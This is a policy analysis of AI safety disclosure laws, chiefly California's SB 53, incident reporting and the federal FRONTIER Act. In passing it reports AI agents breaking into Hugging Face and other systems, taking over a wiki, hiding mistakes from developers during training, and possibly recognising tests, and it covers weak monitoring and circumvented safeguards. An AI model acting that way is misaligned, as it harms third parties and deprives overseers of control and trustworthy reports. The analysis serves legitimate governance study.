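None of the three state laws appears to offer anything like the FAA's promise to people who report their own mistakes. California comes closest to separating the recipient of reports from the enforcer, but it gives the recipient little power to investigate. The EU has the strongest investigative powers, and the institution that holds them can also impose fines. New York's office seems best placed to build up expert staff, though it has no duty to alert other developers when it learns of a shared weakness.

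### Proposals for an AI equivalent

Many of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on what a report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. The designs they compared include a proposal by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for mandatory reporting of near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity. The OECD's 2025 framework calls for a detailed classification of causes from the outset. The European Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a later report. The European approach is closer to the NRC's early call followed by a written analysis, and it suits AI better because a developer may not know the cause for weeks.

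Automatic monitoring will not find everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. That supports opening a channel to staff and users as well as companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed letting users report voluntarily. It also suggested pairing the system with legal safe harbours and letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, which SB 53's yearly summary does only in part. Such a system could be expensive. The report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing the federal government's mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although AI reporting would cover far fewer companies.

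It is harder to defend the report's suggestion that thorough testing before release could exempt a developer from mandatory reporting. Reactors and aircraft go through extensive approval, and their operators still have to report incidents afterwards. Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX failed in ways that approval had missed.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that attacked Hugging Face the next month ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never planned to deploy, so the proposal might have missed most of the activity. Khan identifies two other problems. A developer that releases its model weights cannot see what happens to copies on other people's machines. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

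Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. The proposal modelled its testing regime on the FAA and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would give developers something close to a licence, and give a regulator a penalty it could waive for a company that promptly reported its own mistake.

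## Does disclosure without safety standards give false reassurance?

SB 53 allows a company to release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as it reports the results honestly and follows its own framework. It is a transparency-only law, which requires disclosure but sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The final New York and Illinois laws set no such standard either. Critics argue that such a law could leave the public worse off than no law, because people who know that AI companies publish safety documents may worry less than they should.

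MIRI raised this worry in 2024, and so did Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the one he later signed. The charge combines five claims:

1. Companies write their own standards, so following them proves little.
2. Readers cannot check what companies publish.
3. A published framework looks like safety to people who don't know what it contains.
4. People take a lack of incident reports as good news.
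5. Legislators consider the matter settled.

A disclosure law gives false reassurance only if people think it protects them more than it does. A law that lets companies set their own standards, and leaves readers unable to check them, doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. Overestimating that protection matters most if it delays better protection.

### Companies write their own standards

SB 53 requires disclosure without setting safety standards. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that a company could publish a framework saying that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it thought the risk unimportant. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI also quoted Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

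Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (January 2026) compared the law, SB 53, with a set of principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. The principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. According to the analysis, SB 53 instead offers "disclosure of intentions", and SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles.

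No leading company has published a framework as empty as ARI's example. But ARI also warned that a company could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, and Anthropic did so within three months. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. The version it adopted in February 2026 dropped that commitment.

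*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a later argument about this between Encode's Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Calvin also accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and had accepted large commercial costs for safety in other ways, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse.

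If Calvin's description is right, the two documents could easily mislead a reader. SB 53 holds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, but someone who knew only the better-known scaling policy might assume that California could enforce it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, sets risk tiers for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company's older Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. A duty to publish therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make a wider promise than it had made voluntarily, though a watchdog says the company has not kept it.

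### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when a high risk of hacking occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability (Fortune, 2026).

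OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. So the public learned OpenAI's interpretation of its promise from the same report in which OpenAI explained why the promise did not apply. OpenAI may always have intended that interpretation, but a company that writes its own rules can also interpret them, and outsiders have no neutral body to ask whether the interpretation is right.

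The September complaint is easier to follow because it concerns missing documents. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each, with safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers.

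OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of the models under the Preparedness Framework, and had openly rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. But those assessments left out loss of control, the danger that the attack on Hugging Face had just made prominent.

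This answer leaves two possibilities. OpenAI may never have assigned the tiers, in which case it appears to have broken its own framework. Or it may have assigned them and kept the results private, in which case the argument would be about SB 53's separate duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in a transparency report. Three of OpenAI's four categories, all but harmful manipulation, overlap with the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The system cards don't show which of these happened, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on either complaint.

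Seven months after the law took effect, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that compliance was "unclear". Her remark shows that the legislators who oversee the law had no way to find out whether companies were complying. It is not evidence that companies were breaking the law.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than SB 53 requires, so it is a good test of whether fuller disclosure solves the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists its own weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

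METR compared this argument with evidence the public could not see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

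The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most direct support from 2026 for the charge of false reassurance, since a careful reader of the public report would have overrated the monitoring. That reader would still have been roughly right about the overall risk, but partly for the wrong reason, giving too much credit to the monitoring and too little to the models' limited ability. This could matter a great deal later, because the protection from limited ability disappears as models improve.

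The public knows about the discrepancy only because METR published its review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, although METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. No law required Anthropic to give METR access.

METR gained much more access in the autumn, and its findings became harder to publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Outside readers therefore had to track a threshold that the company could change, and could not see the evidence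 on whether the models had crossed it.

In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, a serious concern that many pessimists would share. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much they were taking on trust. SB 53 similarly requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, but no outsider has seen the full text and can say whether the description is fair.

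### Does a published framework look like safety?

There is little direct evidence on how ordinary people interpret AI safety frameworks, since few have read one. Privacy policies are a close comparison, because in them a company also describes its own conduct, and companies in the United States have generally been free to decide what their policies promise. *Half of Online Americans Don't Know What a Privacy Policy Is* (Smith, 2014) reports a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of American internet users believed that when a company posts a privacy policy, it ensures that their information will be kept confidential. In fact, a company can use its policy to announce that it shares the information widely.

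If people treat safety frameworks the same way, the critics are right about the general public. Journalists, researchers and officials, the audience the California working group had in mind, read the documents more closely. But the warning-shot argument depends on voters being alarmed, and voters are more likely to know that a framework exists than what is in it.

Restaurant hygiene grades were for years a favourite example of disclosure that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on their health inspections and had them display the grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

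Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties showed the same apparent benefit, although none had changed its grading.

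An earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. These studies undermine the claim that grades prevented illness, but they do not show that diners became careless. They are still discouraging for AI, because restaurant grades come from government inspectors who use a common scale, while AI safety frameworks have no such inspectors or scale.

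*The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) examines eight American disclosure systems, including financial reporting, nutrition labels and workplace hazard warnings. It concludes that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that supply it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) is much harsher. It argues that people usually ignore or misunderstand mandated disclosures, and that lawmakers keep choosing them because they are cheap and meet little opposition.

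*Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Disclosure can succeed even if few people read it, because an organisation that expects scrutiny behaves better. SB 53 probably depends more on this effect than on people reading the disclosures. OpenAI's new category for loss of control looks like an example of this effect, and the missing risk tiers suggest that it weakens when nobody checks.

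Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better view of it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid more when the estimate was high suggested $20.16 if the estimators did not know about the incentive and $24.16 if they did. The estimators who knew allowed for the bias, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. A company that has published a model's risks might feel similarly entitled to take them. But a coin-jar experiment is weak evidence about a corporation with lawyers and regulators, and nothing from the first year of SB 53 clearly shows this happening.

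### Does silence pass for good news?

A year without incident reports is weak evidence of safety unless companies look for incidents and report what they find, as the earlier calculation showed. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

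The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. In them it found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had taken place in January, just after SB 53 came into force, and had gone unnoticed for seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found no other cases as serious.

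Anthropic was unusually open about this, and the fourth case came to light partly because an outsider had asked for records. The episode shows that the earlier lack of reports was weak evidence of safety, but not that it had reassured anyone. Officials do not seem to have cited the absence of SB 53 reports as a sign that AI was safe. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

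The risk of false reassurance is greater from 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of incident reports and readers will have an official number to misread. A summary that listed no incidents for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack, would be accurate under the law's definitions but would badly mislead anyone who did not know them. The office could reduce this risk by explaining prominently what the law leaves out.

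### Do legislators consider the matter settled?

Mission Local asked Newsom's office in September about criticism of his veto of SB 1047. A spokesperson answered that the question left out SB 53, which Newsom had signed and which "was designed to be updated". The office was using a transparency-only law to answer people who wanted more. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their opposition, though Khanna's reason was that the federal government should regulate AI.

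Most of the evidence from California suggests that SB 53 did not give false reassurance. Later that month Newsom ordered the review that led to November's proposals for safety standards and mandatory testing. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, kept calling for more regulation. Even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It is hard to know what would have happened in a year with fewer incidents. One former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, "very roughly", have put state policy two years ahead. If that is right, choosing the weaker bill delayed state policy, but the delay would count as false reassurance only if SB 53 had made people stop asking for stricter rules. California's first year is not enough to show whether a disclosure law tends to delay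 stricter rules or to displace them through federal preemption.

### How the replies have fared

Defenders of SB 53 reply that the law makes false statements punishable, that outsiders can use published promises to catch breaches, and that legislators can add verification later.

The penalty is the weakest of these. A breach costs a large developer at most $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If the Midas Project were right about three violations by OpenAI, and a court counted each one once, the largest possible fine would be $3 million, or less than 25 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's rate. A company just above the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would need about 18 hours to earn $1 million, so the maximum fine is largest relative to revenue for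 the smallest companies in the law's top tier.

Companies could still be punished under other laws. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims and practices also relies on public nuisance, a much older legal doctrine than SB 53, and having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. If the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to make sure their safety claims are true, but also a reason to make fewer claims and word them loosely, since an ambiguous promise is hard to prove false.

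The first year better supports the reply about outsiders. The Midas Project based both of its complaints on comparing OpenAI's published promises with what the company released, and SB 53 let it allege violations of the law as well as broken promises. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without its safety information, critics could only complain. This method can find missing or inconsistent paperwork, but it cannot show whether a company ran its tests well. METR could begin to judge that only because Anthropic invited it in. Neither the Midas Project nor METR could compel an answer.

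Legislators can add verification, but it has yet to begin. Bills in Illinois and Michigan already included third-party audits when ARI wrote its paper. Illinois enacted its version in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages risk for years. If the state accepts vague frameworks now, later auditors will have little to check companies against.

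Audits like those in Illinois also wouldn't address ARI's main objection, because they don't judge whether a framework is strong enough. ARI wanted government agencies to be able to set minimum standards, and to have emergency powers if disclosure revealed an imminent catastrophe. California's November proposals include both. Until these or similar proposals become law, a company can tell the state and the public that its model is dangerous, pass every check that SB 53 makes possible, and keep selling the model.

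## Do disclosure laws lead to stronger rules or take their place?

Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it as a first step, since a company can obey it and still sell a model it knows to be dangerous. People disagree about whether such laws lead to stronger rules or take their place.

Some expect a disclosure law to lead to stronger rules, because officials will hire people who can read the reports, learn which failures matter and gather evidence that persuades legislators to go further. Others expect it to take the place of stronger rules. They think companies will accept a weak law to reduce the pressure for a stricter one, then ask Congress to adopt the weak version for the whole country and stop states from adding to it. Congress would do this through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Until then, any state can pass a stricter law, so much of the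 contest has moved to Washington.

### Two executive orders

After the Senate dropped the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois went on to finish their own laws.

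By June 2026 the administration was paying more attention to what AI models could do. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Later that month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways round their safeguards. This was the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. Officials restricted two leading models without an AI safety statute, using evidence from researchers rather than a mandatory report.

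### The GAAIA draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois by making their main requirements national. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft also borrowed from Illinois's audit rule, which the state legislature had passed only days earlier.

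Obernolte's office lists the terms in its *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework. They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as in California. Licensed private auditors would check whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois doesn't require the second check. Employees and contractors who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could win double back pay. Trahan's office said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would get $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

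In exchange, the draft would have preempted every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, including AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI. The preemption would end after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to return to the subject.

The preemption drew most of the criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some opposition came from conservatives who defend states' powers. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls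 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the draft's safety provisions on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

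The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. A developer would have to report any theft of its model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified if the main model's training used more than 10^26 operations. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could still argue that an escape it contained quickly didn't count.

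Penalties would reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there.

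| | GAAIA draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Senate talks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The most advanced models |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not published |
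| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for all large developers | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed assessors as well for the largest | Still in dispute |
| Power to stop a model | Injunctions for violations | Emergency suspension | Power to block release |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | None | Not published |
| State laws | Preempts laws on AI model development for three years | Preempts state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Would override state AI laws |
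| Status | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee | No published text in mid-September |

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, had opposed the GAAIA draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press statements. In another statement there, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, who had concerns about the draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

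The bill is also worse than the draft at building an agency. It would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that creating a new office instead of using CAISI would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". The stepping-stone prediction depends on officials who can learn from reports, so without them a strong list of reportable events would be worth much less.

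### What preemption would remove

Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at the three state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Of the changes California proposed in November, wider incident reporting and mandatory outside testing would fall within those subjects, while a state power to shut down a model might still be allowed. The summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the draft set one of three years.

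In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that if Congress preempted state laws before federal rules were ready, there might be a period with neither. Under the FRONTIER Act, the channel for incident reports could take 180 days to open, and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If preemption began on the day the bill became law, states could not fill the gap. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties applied.

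The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, states could not extend reporting to those models, and the federal office would need a new law to do so.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate Senate bill in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. On 19 November, three House members published an outline of another bipartisan safety bill, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office (2026).

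Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December, but each offered more in exchange for preempting state laws than the one before. The 2025 proposal offered no safety rules, the GAAIA draft offered roughly the state laws' requirements plus stronger audits, and the FRONTIER Act added emergency orders while preempting less state law. This trend doesn't fit the ceiling prediction, although bills often weaken before a vote, as SB 53 did.

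### What the companies wanted

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support for SB 53, and several technology trade associations opposed it. Brookings says OpenAI did not oppose the bill, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it. OpenAI argued for fewer state requirements in a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, saying that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

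OpenAI started supporting SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It then backed stricter laws in New York and Illinois. In June 2026 it proposed federal incident reporting for deployed models only. On 21 August, a month after admitting to the break-in, it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity rules throughout development. No other major AI company had asked for changes to the law.

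OpenAI's stated reason was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". The attack had also given the company direct evidence that a model can do damage before release. OpenAI's broader strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and thought such a law might come early in 2027.

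Reverse federalism could support either prediction. If states keep tightening their rules until Congress copies them, the early laws will have led to stronger ones. If companies persuade the states to agree on modest rules and Congress then preempts anything stricter, the modest rules will have taken the place of stronger ones.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August request could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the monitoring staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument in its 2025 letter. It now says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company already paying those costs has an interest in making its rivals pay them too, as Anthropic had when it backed SB 53.

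The charge applies to some rivals more than others. Most start-ups never train a model above 10^26 operations, so the proposed rules would not apply to them unless California lowered the threshold. The rules would be a heavier burden for a newcomer with enough investment to train a frontier model but little revenue. Such a company would be a serious competitor to OpenAI, but its model could also break into other people's computer systems. Kimura accepted that the rules might help OpenAI and still be necessary.

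A better reason for suspicion is that the request is so narrow. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose the third party's confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki or the models' hiding of mistakes from OpenAI during training. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked the company's talk of reverse federalism, but he welcomed its admission that a model can be dangerous before release, an idea he said was still new to policymakers.

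Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was harsher about the industry. He wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of them had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, SB 53 still had its original four categories.

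### Opposition from people who doubt the danger

Some opponents of disclosure laws think catastrophic risk is too unlikely or too vague to legislate about, so they are neither pessimists nor moderates. They usually object to the cost, to conflicting state rules or to regulation based on speculation.

Defenders of the laws answer the objection about cost by noting that few companies are covered and, like Winter and Bullock, that a report takes little work. But the newer proposals also require yearly audits, licensed assessors and registration fees, so the ease of reporting is no longer enough to answer the objection. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, accepted the FRONTIER Act partly because its tiers base the heavier duties on how much a company spends on AI development and spare smaller firms the "red tape".

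The complaint about conflicting rules persuades many members of Congress. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In 2026 there was little sign of such a patchwork in frontier safety law. The three state laws share their main definitions, and a company that reports within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, though companies do have to file with several offices. The complaint would be stronger if California enacted much stricter rules than the other states, but that is also when preemption would do the most to keep safety rules weak.

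In 2025 the Chamber of Progress objected to investigations over hypothetical harms. A year later models had broken into several organisations' systems, so lawmakers no longer had to rely on forecasts of that danger. A sceptic can still say that nobody was hurt and that OpenAI ran its test carelessly. Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that a duty to report is a small burden if there is nothing to report.

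That reply works for disclosure but not for the stronger rules that disclosure is supposed to lead to. An order suspending a model could cost its developer a lot, and officials would issue it before the predicted harm happened. The FRONTIER Act's hearings, expiry dates and burden of proof are meant to meet this objection. Someone who doubts the danger could therefore support SB 53 but oppose every later step, so a coalition that includes such people will shrink as the rules get stricter.

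### Fourteen months of evidence

The best evidence for the prediction that disclosure laws become a ceiling on regulation comes from New York. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul replaced much of it with text from the weaker SB 53, without any action by Congress.

Illinois, by contrast, started from the same definitions and added audits, which the federal drafts then took up. Both the Illinois vote and the GAAIA draft came before the July attack, so the rules had begun to tighten before the incidents alarmed the public. California's review in November went further still. By early December, however, Illinois's law was the only one of these steps that had been enacted. California had also enacted two laws that set up parts of a system for outside checks.

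The stepping-stone prediction's explanation of why rules should tighten has less support. Mandatory reports did not supply the evidence that moved officials in 2026, since the state concluded that SB 53 did not cover the July attack. No agency had gained much expertise from reading reports, and New York's new office begins work only in 2027. The early laws mainly contributed wording, which let legislators in Illinois and Congress start from definitions that companies had already accepted and argue about which conditions to remove. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents is SB 53's list with two conditions removed.

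Fourteen months is too short a time to show whether that wording leads to stricter laws or only to stricter drafts. Nobody can know what California would have done without SB 53, and the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to separate the law's influence from the incident's. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. California's next governor has promised to act on new AI legislation that same month, so the state may adopt stricter rules before Congress decides whether to allow states to do so.
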